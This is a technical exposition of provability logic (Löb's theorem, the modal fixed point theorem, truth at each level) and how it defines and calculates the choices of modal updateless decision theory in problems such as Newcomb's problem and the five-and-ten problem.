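The first condition covers occurrences of p outside boxes. For occurrences inside one box, distribution turns □(p ↔ q) into □p ↔ □q. For boxes within boxes, □X → □□X adds the extra boxes needed. *Proof Theory for Bimodal Provability Logics* (2026) states the same rule for systems with two kinds of box, where the equivalence must be provable in both senses. If PA proves p ↔ q, the second condition follows by necessitation, so p and q can replace each other anywhere.

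The sentence "I take action 1" may be true of an agent without PA proving it. It then has the same truth value as ⊤, but replacing it with ⊤ inside a box would wrongly treat the action as provable and bring back the spurious proofs that the oracle was meant to prevent.

### Fixed points

If an agent's action depends on what PA proves about that action, the sentence "the agent takes the action" satisfies an equation of the form p ↔ φ(p). A sentence that solves such an equation, up to provable equivalence, is a fixed point of φ. Some equations have no solution, such as p ↔ ¬p, and others have more than one, such as p ↔ p, which every sentence satisfies. Both problems arise because p occurs outside a box. A formula is modalized in p if p occurs only inside boxes. The formulas ¬□p and □(p → q) are modalized in p, but p ∧ □p is not.

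Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin independently proved the fixed point theorem in 1975. Boolos (2010), in *The fixed point theorem*, calls it "the most striking application of modal logic" to the study of provability. For every φ(p) that is modalized in p, it guarantees three things:

- **Existence.** There is a formula H without p for which GL proves H ↔ φ(H). H contains no variables that are not already in φ.
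- **Uniqueness.** If H and K are both fixed points of φ, GL proves H ↔ K.
- **Computability.** An algorithm finds H from φ.

The theorem removes the self-reference, since H is equivalent to the original sentence but doesn't mention itself. Uniqueness also extends beyond modal formulas. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, show that if two sentences of arithmetic satisfy the same modalized equation in PA, then PA proves them equivalent. For example, "This program returns 1" is a sentence about source code, not a modal formula, but if PA proves that it satisfies p ↔ φ(p), then PA also proves it equivalent to H. This holds regardless of the programming language and of how proofs are encoded as numbers.

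The equation p ↔ □p describes Henkin's sentence, which asserts its own provability. The solution is ⊤. GL proves ⊤, so by necessitation it proves □⊤, and hence ⊤ ↔ □⊤. Any solution is provably equivalent to ⊤, because if PA proves p ↔ □p for some sentence p, then it proves □p → p, and by Löb's theorem it proves p.

The equation p ↔ ¬□p describes Gödel's sentence G, and its solution is ¬□⊥. Substituting ¬□⊥ for p gives ¬□⊥ ↔ ¬□¬□⊥, which is equivalent to □⊥ ↔ □¬□⊥. The left side implies the right because a contradiction implies everything, and the right implies the left by Löb's axiom. For uniqueness, suppose PA proves p ↔ ¬□p.

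1. From p → ¬□p, necessitation and distribution give □p → □¬□p.
2. GL also proves □p → □□p. So if PA proves p, it proves both □p and ¬□p, which gives □p → □⊥.
3. Since □⊥ → □p holds anyway, PA proves □p ↔ □⊥.
4. Then p, which is equivalent to ¬□p, is equivalent to ¬□⊥.

G is therefore not just a consequence of PA's consistency but provably equivalent to it.

Arbital's *Fixed point theorem of provability logic* gives a mechanical recipe for such calculations. If p appears in φ(p) only inside one outermost box, we replace that whole boxed part with ⊤, then substitute the result for p in φ(p). For ¬□p, the replacement gives ¬⊤, which is ⊥, and substituting ⊥ for p gives ¬□⊥. If there are several such boxes, we set them to ⊤ one at a time, solving the smaller equation each time. We then go back to φ(p) and substitute each solution for p inside the box that was set to ⊤ to obtain it.

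The recipe relies on Löb's axiom. For an equation p ↔ □φ(p), the recipe gives H = □φ(⊤), and *Proof Theory for Bimodal Provability Logics* confirms that this is a fixed point. If H is true, then PA proves H, so H and ⊤ are interchangeable inside the box and □φ(⊤) implies □φ(H). Conversely, if □φ(H) is true, then PA proves φ(H). PA also proves that if H is true, φ(H) and φ(⊤) are equivalent, so it proves H → φ(⊤). Since H is □φ(⊤), this is □φ(⊤) → φ(⊤), and Löb's axiom gives □φ(⊤), which is H.

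The chicken rule gives an equation of this type. If an agent takes an action if and only if PA proves that it doesn't, the action satisfies p ↔ □¬p. The recipe gives the solution □¬⊤, which is equivalent to □⊥. PA therefore proves p ↔ □⊥, meaning that the agent takes the action if and only if PA is inconsistent. If PA is consistent, it cannot prove that the agent avoids the action, because that would amount to proving Con(PA).

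The theorem also covers several equations at once, as long as the variables they define occur only inside boxes. Suppose program P returns 1 exactly if PA proves that program Q returns 1, and Q returns 1 exactly if PA does not prove that P returns 1. If p means "P returns 1" and q means "Q returns 1", the equations are p ↔ □q and q ↔ ¬□p. Substituting the second into the first gives p ↔ □¬□p. By the earlier exercise, □¬□p implies □⊥, and the reverse is immediate, so p is equivalent to □⊥. Then q is equivalent to ¬□□⊥. Since PA is sound, it proves neither ⊥ nor □⊥, so P does not return 1 and Q does.

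### Stronger theories

PA cannot prove either of these results about P and Q, but a stronger theory can. GL can express provability in the stronger theory without a new symbol. Any proof of X that uses an extra axiom φ can be turned into a PA proof of φ → X, so PA with φ added proves X exactly when PA proves φ → X. GL writes this as □(φ → X). With Con(PA) as the extra axiom, the formula is □(¬□⊥ → X), where the inner box still refers to provability in PA alone.

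Barasz and colleagues use a whole series of such theories. PA+0 is PA, and each PA+(n+1) is PA+n with the added axiom that PA+n is consistent. Let □ⁿ⊥ stand for ⊥ with n boxes in front. Then PA+n amounts to PA with the single axiom ¬□ⁿ⊥:

1. PA+1 adds Con(PA), which is ¬□⊥.
2. PA+1 is inconsistent if PA proves ¬□⊥ → ⊥. This formula is provably equivalent to □⊥, so the swapping rule turns "PA+1 is consistent" into ¬□□⊥.
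3. PA+2 therefore has the axioms ¬□⊥ and ¬□□⊥. The second implies the first, because GL proves □⊥ → □□⊥, so the second is enough.
4. The same steps lead from each n to the next. PA+n is inconsistent if PA proves ¬□ⁿ⊥ → ⊥, which is equivalent to □ⁿ⊥, so its consistency is ¬□ⁿ⁺¹⊥.

Each theory in the series is strictly stronger than the one before. Suppose PA+n could prove the next theory's axiom, ¬□ⁿ⁺¹⊥. Then PA would prove ¬□ⁿ⊥ → ¬□ⁿ⁺¹⊥ and its contrapositive, □ⁿ⁺¹⊥ → □ⁿ⊥. The contrapositive is □X → X with X = □ⁿ⊥, so by Löb's theorem PA would prove □ⁿ⊥. If PA is sound, it cannot prove this, because □ⁿ⊥ is false for every n.

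The added axioms make it possible to prove some of the oracle's "no" answers. If PA proves ¬X, then PA+1 proves ¬□X, because PA would be inconsistent if it also proved X. Barasz and colleagues rely on this when one program has to prove that another will find no proof of cooperation. More deeply nested questions require stronger theories. The statement that P does not return 1 is equivalent to ¬□⊥, so PA+1 is enough to prove it, while the statement that Q returns 1 is equivalent to ¬□□⊥ and requires PA+2.

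## How modal UDT defines counterfactuals and chooses an action

With a symbol for "PA proves", one can write an agent that acts on proofs as a formula. Slepnev did this under his forum name, as cousin_it (2017), in *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality*. The forum's date is misleading, because the discussion of the post belongs to 2014 to 2015. He starts with an agent that can do one thing, a, and wants one thing, o. It does a exactly if PA proves that doing a implies o:

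a ↔ □(a → o)

On the right-hand side, a appears only inside the box. The fixed point theorem therefore gives one solution, up to provable equivalence, once we specify how o depends on a. If o contains no boxes, it is always true, always false, the same as a, or the opposite of a.

| o | The equation becomes | Solution for a | What the agent does | Is o true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ⊤ | a ↔ □(a → ⊤) | ⊤ | acts | yes |
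| ⊥ | a ↔ □(a → ⊥) | □⊥ | does nothing | no |
| a | a ↔ □(a → a) | ⊤ | acts | yes |
| ¬a | a ↔ □(a → ¬a) | □⊥ | does nothing | yes |

If o is ⊤ or a, the implication inside the box is a tautology, so PA proves it and the agent acts. If o is ⊥ or ¬a, the implication is equivalent to ¬a, and the equation becomes a ↔ □¬a. The previous section showed that the solution is □⊥. Since PA is consistent, □⊥ is false and the agent does nothing.

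The agent gets o in every case except the one where o is false whatever it does, but it doesn't always get o by finding a proof. When o is ¬a, the agent finds no proof that acting leads to o, so it does nothing, which is the right choice. PA cannot prove that the agent succeeds in this case, because o is equivalent to ¬□⊥, which is Con(PA).

Slepnev calls this relation between action and outcome "logical causality". The sentence for the outcome contains the sentence for the action, and the agent can use proofs to find out what the action implies about the outcome, even though both are just sentences about numbers and it makes no sense to say that 1 + 1 = 2 causes 2 + 2 = 4. In the comments on the post, Abram Demski objected that the name suggests the method can answer questions like "What if π=3?", when it only handles suppositions about the agent's own action.

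### The general rule

Modal UDT applies the same idea to m actions and n outcomes:

```
for j = 1, ..., n:          # outcomes, best first
    for i = 1, ..., m:      # actions, in a fixed order
        if PA proves "A_i → U_j":
            take action i and stop
take the default action
```

The sentences the agent tests are its counterfactuals. This definition leaves open whether provability is a good reading of "would". Because the lists of actions and outcomes are finite, the agent queries the provability oracle at most m × n times and always reaches a decision.

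Slepnev words the rule slightly differently, but it leads to the same choice. His agent first collects every provable implication from an action to an outcome, then picks the action paired with the best outcome, breaking ties by a fixed order. The default action is arbitrary. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, use the first action on the list.

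### From the program to formulas

With two actions and two outcomes, the agent asks about four implications, in this order: A_1 → U_1, A_2 → U_1, A_1 → U_2 and A_2 → U_2. Let action 2 be the default. The agent takes action 1 if the answer about A_1 → U_1 is yes. It also takes action 1 if PA proves neither A_1 → U_1 nor A_2 → U_1 but does prove A_1 → U_2. In all other cases it takes action 2. As formulas, simplified a little, this becomes:

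- A_1 ↔ □(A_1 → U_1) ∨ (¬□(A_2 → U_1) ∧ □(A_1 → U_2))
- A_2 ↔ ¬□(A_1 → U_1) ∧ (□(A_2 → U_1) ∨ ¬□(A_1 → U_2))

For longer lists, we arrange all pairs of an outcome and an action in the order of the search. The formula for action i is true when, for some outcome j, PA proves A_i → U_j and does not prove the implication for any earlier pair. The formula for the default action is also true when PA proves none of the implications.

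Exactly one of these formulas is true, whatever the oracle answers. If any question gets a yes, the agent takes the action in the first one that does. Otherwise, it takes the default. This follows from ordinary logic, so GL proves it. PA therefore proves that the agent takes exactly one action, even when PA cannot prove which.

A more mechanical translation works for any program that chooses by asking the oracle a fixed, finite list of questions. We list every possible pattern of answers and run the program on each. The formula for action i is true exactly when the real answers match a pattern on which the program returns i. The agent above asks four questions, so there are 16 patterns, and it returns action 1 on ten of them and action 2 on six.

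So far these are formulas about formulas, and the agent is supposed to be a program. The connection between the two takes four steps:

1. Let A_i stand for the arithmetic sentence "program A halts and returns i", and U_j for the corresponding sentence about the universe. Such sentences exist even for programs that consult the oracle, because arithmetic can express "PA proves X".
2. PA can inspect the agent's source code and prove that the sentences A_i satisfy the equations above. From the universe's source code, it can prove how each U_j depends on the agent's action.
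3. Substituting the universe's equations into the agent's gives equations for the A_i alone, with every A_i on the right-hand side inside a box.
4. These equations have a modal solution. Since uniqueness extends to all sentences of arithmetic, PA proves that "program A returns i" is equivalent to that solution.

For example, suppose U() returns 10 if A() returns 1, and 5 otherwise. Suppose also that A() returns 1 exactly if PA proves that returning 1 yields 10. Let A_1 mean that A() returns 1, and U_1 that U() returns 10. PA then proves U_1 ↔ A_1 and A_1 ↔ □(A_1 → U_1). Replacing U_1 with A_1 in the second formula gives A_1 ↔ □(A_1 → A_1), so A_1 is equivalent to ⊤ and A() returns 1.

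### Decision problems and decision theories

Comparing agents across many universes requires separating the agent from the universe. Fallenstein proposed a way to do this in a comment on Slepnev's post and later refined it. In the definitions below, lowercase letters mark the empty slots.

- A **universe** is a list of formulas U_1, …, U_n without variables, for which GL proves that exactly one is true. Events that the agent values equally count as one outcome. If three events are tied for best, U_1 is the sentence that one of them occurs.
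- A **decision problem** is a universe with slots for an agent's actions. It consists of formulas P_1, …, P_n in the variables a_1, …, a_m, and again GL proves that exactly one is true.
- A **decision theory** is an agent with slots for a universe. It consists of formulas T_1, …, T_m in the variables u_1, …, u_n. GL proves that exactly one is true, and the variables occur only inside boxes.

Newcomb's problem is the pair P_1 = a_1 and P_2 = ¬a_1, since the agent gets the million if and only if it takes one box. The formulas of modal UDT also contain the agent's actions, as in □(a_i → u_j). Because the a_i also appear inside □, the fixed point theorem can eliminate them, leaving formulas that contain only the u_j.

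The definitions treat the agent and the universe differently because a universe can run its agent, whereas the agent can only prove things about its universe. In modal terms, a variable outside a box corresponds to running a program, and a variable inside a box to proving something about it. A decision problem may use both, for instance when it contains a predictor that searches for proofs about the agent.

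Without this restriction, a rule can fail to define an action. Suppose an agent in Newcomb's problem takes one box exactly if it does not get the million, so that T_1 = ¬u_1. Since u_1 is the same as a_1 in this problem, the result is A_1 ↔ ¬A_1, which no sentence satisfies. If u_1 is placed inside □, the rule becomes T_1 = ¬□u_1, and the agent takes one box exactly if PA does not prove that it gets the million. This gives A_1 ↔ ¬□A_1, the equation for Gödel's sentence. Its solution is ¬□⊥, which is true, so this agent takes one box and gets the million.

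In general, every decision theory has one well-defined result on every decision problem with matching numbers of actions and outcomes:

1. Put P_j into each slot u_j of the decision theory. All these slots lie inside boxes, so every a_i in the resulting formulas lies inside a box as well.
2. The fixed point theorem then supplies formulas A_1, …, A_m without variables that satisfy A_i ↔ T_i(P_1(A), …, P_n(A)), where A is short for the whole list of actions. Any other solution is provably equivalent to this one.
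3. Let U_j be P_j(A). Since different solutions for A are provably equivalent, they can replace each other even inside boxes, so U_j is also unique up to provable equivalence.
4. None of these formulas has a variable left, so each is a definite sentence of arithmetic. Exactly one A_i and exactly one U_j are true.

It therefore always makes sense to ask what a decision theory does on a problem and which outcome it gets, even if the theory or the problem isn't sensible. PA may be unable to prove the answer.

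### Newcomb's problem and the order of the actions

In Newcomb's problem, U_1 is equivalent to A_1 and U_2 to A_2. The agent first checks whether PA proves A_1 → U_1. It does, so the agent takes one box and gets the million. PA can verify that this proof exists, so it also proves A_1.

Unlike Slepnev's 2011 agent, this agent does not keep PA from proving what it will do. PA proves that the agent does not take both boxes, and therefore proves A_2 → U_1 ("if the agent takes both boxes, it gets the million"). This implication is spurious but harmless, since the agent already gets the million by taking one box.

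Suppose we number the actions the other way round, so that action 1 is taking both boxes and action 2 is taking one. U_1 is now equivalent to A_2. The agent again first checks whether PA proves A_1 → U_1. Since the agent takes only one action, this implication is equivalent to ¬A_1, so the agent takes both boxes if PA proves that it won't. Otherwise, it goes on to A_2 → U_1, which PA proves, and takes one box. So A_1 ↔ □¬A_1, and A_1 is equivalent to □⊥.

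The agent would take both boxes only if PA were inconsistent. It therefore still takes one box, but with this numbering PA can no longer prove that it does.

The five-and-ten problem has the same formulas, with the $10 bill in place of the single box and the $5 bill in place of both boxes. The better outcome occurs if and only if the agent takes the better action. Modal UDT therefore takes the $10 in either order, whereas the earlier proof-searching agent's own reasoning led it to take the $5.

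### Why spurious proofs do no harm

Slepnev's post originally said that the design made spurious implications unprovable. Fallenstein commented that this was not quite true, giving the example of an agent choosing between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. If the agent considers the $10 first, PA proves that it takes the $10, and hence that taking the $5 would yield $10. Slepnev accepted Fallenstein's weaker statement that the agent either gets the best outcome or finds no spurious implications. Another reader concluded that, of the spurious implications, the design has to eliminate "only the malignant ones".

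The proof is short. Suppose PA proves that the agent does not take some action k.

1. PA then proves A_k → U_1, because a false premise implies everything.
2. The agent's search therefore stops while it is still asking about outcome 1, either at action k or at an earlier action. Call the action where it stops i.
3. The agent takes action i, so A_i is true. PA proves A_i → U_1, and PA is sound, so U_1 is true as well.

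So if PA refutes any action, the agent gets the best outcome on the list. Action i also differs from k, since otherwise the agent would take an action that a sound theory proves it does not take.

If the agent gets anything worse than outcome 1, there is no action that PA proves the agent won't take. PA then proves at most one outcome for each action, because proofs that an action leads to two different outcomes would together prove that the agent doesn't take it. So none of the implications the agent finds are spurious.

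Together, these cases guarantee that if PA proves that some action leads to outcome j, the agent gets outcome j or a better one. In particular, if PA proves the true outcome of every action, modal UDT gets the best outcome available. The guarantee does not cover a good outcome if PA cannot prove that any action leads to it.

Soares and Fallenstein give nearly the same argument but base it on the consistency of PA. As with the chicken rule, consistency alone is too weak.

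They also apply the rule to a Prisoner's Dilemma between two identical agents. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 3, and the cooperator gets 0. The outcomes, from best to worst, are therefore 3, 2, 1 and 0, though identical agents can only reach 2 and 1. Let A_1 be cooperating and A_2 defecting. The search goes as follows:

1. Does PA prove A_1 → U_1, that cooperating yields 3? PA knows that nobody gets 3, so this asks whether PA refutes A_1. If it did, the agent would cooperate, and PA would have proved a falsehood. The answer is no.
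2. Does PA prove A_2 → U_1, that defecting yields 3? This asks whether PA refutes A_2. If it did, the agent would defect, so the answer is again no.
3. Does PA prove A_1 → U_2, that cooperating yields 2? It does, because the other player runs the same program. The agent cooperates.

The questions about the unattainable payoff of 3 replace the chicken rule, so the agent needs no separate instruction to take any action it can prove it won't take. Slepnev remarked in the comments that the rule had disappeared and that he couldn't remember why they had needed it. Fallenstein answered that the 2011 agent had looked for only one payoff per action, whereas modal UDT checks every action for the best outcome before checking for any worse one. Fallenstein had learned from Will Sawin that an agent could play chicken implicitly, and thought that Sawin had credited the idea to Slepnev.

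### Where updatelessness comes in

The agent receives no observations, so whoever writes the decision problem has to build in updatelessness by letting each A_i stand for a whole policy.

An example from Soares and Fallenstein shows the difference this makes. A researcher has the source code of an automated trader and can predict it perfectly. The researcher can release a virus that will cost the researcher and the trader at least $150 million each unless the trader pays $100 million within a day. The researcher is very cautious and releases the virus only if the trader is going to pay.

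Suppose the actions are policies, so that A_1 is "pay if the virus appears" and A_2 is "refuse if the virus appears". The trader loses $100 million under A_1 but nothing under A_2, because the researcher never releases the virus. PA can prove the implication from each policy to its outcome, given a description of the situation, so modal UDT chooses A_2.

Now suppose someone describes the problem from the moment the virus has appeared, treating its release as a fixed fact. Paying then costs $100 million and refusing costs $150 million, so the same search selects paying. Soares and Fallenstein make the corresponding point about causal decision theory. An agent using it pays once the virus is out but would prefer to have been built to refuse.

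Slepnev's original version can express policies directly, because his agent assigns true or false to several variables at once, and each variable can stand for the response to a different observation. In his example, the agent's goal is to make a_1 ∧ ¬a_2 true. If a_1 means "act after seeing heads" and a_2 means "act after seeing tails", there are four policies, and the agent's goal is met only by acting after heads and not after tails. PA proves that this policy leads to the desired outcome. If the agent actually adopted a different policy, PA could not prove the same of that policy, because the statement would be false. The agent therefore adopts the right policy. However, the number of policies grows quickly with the number of observations. With two possible responses to each of ten observations, there are 1,024 policies.

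### Probabilities and partial knowledge

Modal UDT uses no probabilities, so it needs only a ranking of the outcomes and ignores how much better one is than another. For problems with a coin flip, Demski suggested letting the outcomes stand for expected payoffs. In counterfactual mugging with a fair coin, U_1 could be "the expected payoff is $5,050" and U_2 "the expected payoff is $100". PA can then prove which expected payoff each policy leads to. This works if the problem states all the probabilities exactly, but Demski noted that in complicated situations expected values are usually too hard to compute and have to be approximated.

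Modal UDT also leaves out uncertainty about mathematics. Soares and Fallenstein point out that an agent that maximised expected utility under such uncertainty would again have to condition on actions of probability zero. Demski thought that an explicit chicken rule might still be useful to prevent this.

Even without probabilities, the search ignores partial knowledge about an action. Suppose option 1 pays $100 if PA is consistent and $50 if it is not, while option 2 pays $1. Option 1 is better either way, and PA can prove this. Modal UDT nevertheless takes the $1, as one can calculate by going through its questions:

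1. **Does option 1 yield $100?** If PA proved this, the agent would take option 1 at once. PA could verify that, so it would prove that the agent gets $100, and hence that PA is consistent. By Gödel's theorem, it cannot.
2. **Does option 2 yield $100?** PA knows that option 2 pays $1, so a proof would amount to a refutation of A_2. The agent would then take option 2 and make the refutation false.
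3. **Does option 1 yield $50?** If PA proved this, the agent would take option 1 and, since PA is sound, receive $50. But PA is consistent, so option 1 pays $100.
4. **Does option 2 yield $50?** The answer is no for the same reason as with $100.
5. **Does option 1 yield $1?** A proof would amount to a refutation of A_1, and the agent would respond by taking option 1.
6. **Does option 2 yield $1?** PA proves this, so the agent takes option 2.

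Demski also proposed searching for lower bounds on the payoff instead of exact values, which would solve this problem. The agent would first check each option for a proof that it yields at least $100, and would still find none. It would then find a proof that option 1 yields at least $50, take that option and receive $100.

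## Calculating what the agent will do

Working out that modal UDT takes the $1 required a separate argument for each of its six questions. Such arguments are slow and easy to get wrong. When a finite list of modal formulas describes the whole problem, a short mechanical calculation can replace them.

The agent's need for a provability oracle doesn't necessarily prevent us from calculating what it will do, because it needs the oracle only to handle arbitrary universes. Suppose a universe pays $10 for action 1 if some unrelated program X halts, and $5 in every other case. The agent first asks whether PA proves that action 1 yields $10. If X halts, PA can prove this by tracing X's run, so the answer is yes. Conversely, if the answer is yes, the agent takes action 1 and, since PA is sound, gets the $10, so X halts. An algorithm that could always answer the agent's first question would therefore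 decide which programs halt, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

To find out what the agent does in Newcomb's problem, we only need to decide whether a formula of GL without variables is true. Once the problem is written as modal formulas, the fixed point theorem turns "the agent takes one box" into such a formula. In 1975 Harvey Friedman published a list of 102 open problems in logic, one of which was whether an algorithm can tell which of these sentences are true. He built the sentences from "PA is consistent" using "not", "and" and "PA + A is consistent", which is ¬□¬A in modal notation. *On deciding the truth of certain statements involving the notion of consistency* (Boolos, 1976) showed that such an algorithm exists.

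Slepnev's slides, *Models of decision-making based on logical counterfactuals*, make the same distinction, listing the version in provability logic as decidable and programs that look for proofs as "undecidable in general". Arbital's *Modal combat* likewise gives its agents a halting oracle, then points out that there is a quick way to evaluate what they do. But the calculation requires somebody to supply the modal formulas. In the example with program X, the formulas would contain a variable for "X halts", and the calculation would go no further than that variable.

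### Truth at each level

The method assigns every formula a truth value at level 0, then at level 1, and so on, by these rules:

- Within a level, "and", "or", "not" and "if … then" work as usual. ⊤ is true and ⊥ is false at every level.
- At level 0, every formula of the form □X is true.
- At any later level, □X is true if X was true at all lower levels, and false otherwise.

After finitely many levels the values stop changing. The value that persists is the truth about the ordinary natural numbers.

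The sentence ¬□⊥ is Con(PA), the statement that PA is consistent. At level 0, every sentence that starts with a box is true, so □⊥ is true and ¬□⊥ is false. From level 1 on, □⊥ is false because ⊥ was false at level 0, so ¬□⊥ is true. The sentence □¬□⊥ is true at level 0 but false from level 1 on, because ¬□⊥ was false at level 0. According to the values that persist, PA is consistent but does not prove its own consistency.

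The method also works directly on equations, with no need to solve them first. The programs P and Q from the discussion of fixed points satisfied p ↔ □q and q ↔ ¬□p. Their levels are:

| Level | □q, and so p | □p | ¬□p, and so q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | true | false |
| 1 | false | true | false |
| 2 and above | false | false | true |

So P does not return 1 and Q does, as before. Since p and q occur only inside boxes on the right-hand sides, their values at one level depend only on lower levels, and the calculation can always continue. With an equation such as p ↔ ¬p, the calculation would get stuck at level 0. The solutions from the fixed point theorem also satisfy the equations at every level, so they must have the same values.

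We calculate each level of a decision problem in three steps. First, we use the lower levels to find the truth values of the boxes. These determine the agent's action, because the formulas of a decision theory mention the universe only inside boxes. The action and the truth values of the boxes then determine the outcome.

### What the levels mean

The formula □ⁿ⊥ is true at levels 0 to n − 1 and false from level n on. Since ¬□ⁿ⁺¹⊥ says that PA+n is consistent, level n describes an imaginary situation in which PA+n is inconsistent but all the weaker theories in the series are consistent. At level 0, PA is inconsistent and therefore proves everything, so every statement that begins with a box is true there. In reality all these theories are consistent, so no single level describes the ordinary numbers, and we have to look at what happens as the levels go up.

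PA proves a variable-free formula exactly when it is true at every level. PA+n, which adds the axiom ¬□ⁿ⊥, proves it exactly when it is true at every level from n upwards. In the table, "Q returns 1" is true from level 2 upwards, so PA+2 proves it and PA+1 does not. For agents that search for proofs in PA+n, the rule is that "PA+n proves X" is true at a level if X is true at every lower level from n upwards.

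It follows that every true variable-free formula has a proof in some PA+n. The same is not true of arithmetic sentences in general. Barasz and colleagues mention the sentence "PA+ω is consistent", where PA+ω combines all the theories PA+n. None of those theories can prove or refute it. An agent whose action depended on that sentence would be well defined, but no variable-free modal formula could describe the agent.

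### Why the calculation stops

From one level to the next, a box can switch from true to false but never back. If □X is false at some level, X is false at a lower one, and that lower level is also below every higher level, so □X stays false. A problem with b different boxes therefore has at most b switches.

If no box switches at some level, every formula has the same value as at the previous level. Nothing has then changed that could make a box switch at the next level, so no box switches there or at any later level. At least one of the b switches must therefore happen at each level after level 0 until the values settle. All values are final by level b, so the calculation needs at most b + 1 levels, counting level 0.

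It remains to show that the final values are correct. One half of the argument is that everything GL proves is true at every level. The interesting case is Löb's axiom, □(□X → X) → □X. Suppose □(□X → X) is true at level n, so that □X → X is true at all lower levels. If there are lower levels, □X is true at level 0 because no level is below it, and so X is true there. Then □X is true at level 1, so X is too, and so on up to level n − 1. Hence □X is true at level n, as the axiom requires.

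The other half is that GL proves every variable-free formula that is true at all levels. The proof relies on a normal form theorem, which Boolos (2010), in *On GL*, describes as one of the oldest results of the subject. By this theorem, GL proves each variable-free formula equivalent to a combination of the formulas □ⁱ⊥, using only "and", "or" and "not". This is plausible because if X first fails at level k, □X is true at levels 0 to k and false afterwards, just like □ᵏ⁺¹⊥.

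If a combination of these formulas is true at every level, GL proves it. GL proves □ⁱ⊥ → □ⁱ⁺¹⊥ for each i, so once one formula in the series □⊥, □□⊥, □□□⊥, … is true, all later ones are. The combination contains finitely many of these formulas, and every pattern of truth values that the implications allow for them occurs at some level. The combination is therefore true under every allowed pattern, so it follows from the implications by propositional logic.

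By Solovay's theorem, PA proves a variable-free X exactly when X is true at every level, which is also exactly when □X is true at every level. Each box therefore settles on its actual truth value, and these values determine the truth value of the whole formula.

In Lean, Saitou and Noguchi define the trace of a formula as the set of heights at which it can fail. For a variable-free formula, its trace is the set of levels marked "false". Two variable-free formulas with the same trace are provably equivalent.

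### A predictor that searches for proofs

In Slepnev's slides, the predictor in Newcomb's problem is a sentence P with the equation P ↔ A_1. The predictor foresees one-boxing if and only if the agent takes one box. Writers on LessWrong usually call such a predictor Omega. Now let Omega reach its prediction by proof, so that it puts the million in the box if and only if PA proves that the agent takes one box. The equation becomes P ↔ □A_1, and an empty box now only means that Omega found no proof. The agent may still take just that box. With A_1 for taking one box and A_2 for taking both, the outcomes are:

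- U_1, $1,001,000: A_2 ∧ □A_1
- U_2, $1,000,000: A_1 ∧ □A_1
- U_3, $1,000: A_2 ∧ ¬□A_1
- U_4, $0: A_1 ∧ ¬□A_1

For each outcome, starting with the best, let the agent first ask about taking one box and then about taking both. That makes eight questions, from A_1 → U_1 to A_2 → U_4. With □A_1 there are nine boxes, so the values must settle by level 9. They settle sooner:

| Level | First implication with a yes | Agent takes | □A_1 | Payoff |
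|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A_1 → U_1 | one box | true | $1,000,000 |
| 1 | A_2 → U_1 | both | true | $1,001,000 |
| 2 | A_2 → U_1 | both | false | $1,000 |
| 3 | A_1 → U_2 | one box | false | $0 |
| 4 and above | none | the default | false | $0 or $1,000 |

At level 0 every answer is yes, so the agent stops at the first question and takes one box. □A_1 is true, so the box is full, and the agent gets $1,000,000. A_1 → U_1 is therefore false at level 0, because A_1 is true and U_1 requires taking both boxes.

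At level 1, the answer to the first question is therefore no. The second implication, A_2 → U_1, was true at level 0 because its premise was false. The agent takes both boxes, and the box is still full because A_1 was true at level 0.

At level 2 the second answer is still yes, since taking both boxes yielded $1,001,000 at level 1. But A_1 was false at level 1, so □A_1 is false from here on. The agent takes both boxes and gets only $1,000, which makes A_2 → U_1 false.

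At level 3 the agent reaches its third question, whether taking one box yields $1,000,000. That implication was true at level 0, where the agent took one box and got $1,000,000. It was also true at levels 1 and 2, because the agent took both boxes there. So at level 3 the agent takes one box, which is empty at this level.

After that, each of the eight implications has failed at some level. Taking one box led to $1,000,000 at level 0 and to nothing at level 3, while taking both led to $1,001,000 at level 1 and to $1,000 at level 2. PA therefore proves none of the implications, and the agent takes its default action from then on. It gets $1,000 if the default is taking both boxes and nothing if the default is taking one.

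Slepnev's equation P ↔ A_1 differs from the previous one only in lacking the provability operator □ in front of A_1. With this equation, an agent using the same search takes one box at level 0, both boxes at level 1, and one box from level 2 on, so it receives $1,000,000.

### A tempting proof that fails

One can easily argue that the agent must take one box. Suppose PA proves A_1. Omega then fills the box, and PA can verify this, so PA proves that taking one box yields $1,000,000. The agent finds that proof and takes one box. So if PA proves A_1, then A_1 is true, and by Löb's theorem PA proves A_1.

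The mistake is in the sentence about the agent finding the proof. If PA proves A_1, it also proves that the agent does not take both boxes, and therefore, spuriously, that taking both yields $1,001,000. The agent checks that outcome first, so it would take both boxes, and PA would have proved a false statement.

The earlier guarantee leads to the same conclusion for any order of the actions. If PA refutes an action, modal UDT gets the best outcome on the list. A proof of A_1 would refute A_2, so the agent would have to get $1,001,000. It can only get that by taking both boxes, which contradicts A_1. PA therefore does not prove A_1, and Omega leaves the box empty. Modal UDT would act on a spurious proof if it found one, which did no harm in the ordinary Newcomb's problem but costs the agent the million here. The one-line program "return 1" provably takes one box and gets the million.

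### Asking about both boxes first

Now keep the labels but let the agent ask about A_2 before A_1 for each outcome.

| Level | First implication with a yes | Agent takes | □A_1 | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A_2 → U_1 | both | true | $1,001,000 |
| 1 | A_2 → U_1 | both | false | $1,000 |
| 2 | A_1 → U_1 | one box | false | $0 |
| 3 and above | A_1 → U_4 | one box | false | $0 |

This time the agent finds a proof in PA, but only that taking one box leads to the worst outcome on the list, which is getting nothing. It therefore takes one box, whatever its default action is.

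The levels explain how that can happen. □A_1 is true only at level 0, so PA proves that if the box is full, PA is inconsistent. The agent takes both boxes at that level, so PA also proves that if the agent takes one box, the box is empty. PA can prove that taking both pays either $1,001,000 or $1,000, but it cannot rule out $1,001,000 without proving its own consistency. Both amounts are better than nothing, but the search only accepts a proof of one definite outcome. The same weakness made it prefer $1 to an option worth at least $50.

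Demski's suggestion of searching for lower bounds helps here too, though it doesn't earn the agent the million. If the agent asks whether an action yields at least outcome j, the levels settle on taking both boxes, for $1,000, whichever action it asks about first and whatever its default. Keeping exact outcomes but moving the agent from PA to PA+1, while Omega keeps PA, doesn't earn the million either. If the agent asks first about taking both boxes, it now takes both and gets $1,000, because PA+1 can rule out the full box. If it asks first about taking one box, it still ends up taking its default action, one level later than before.

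### The 2015 program

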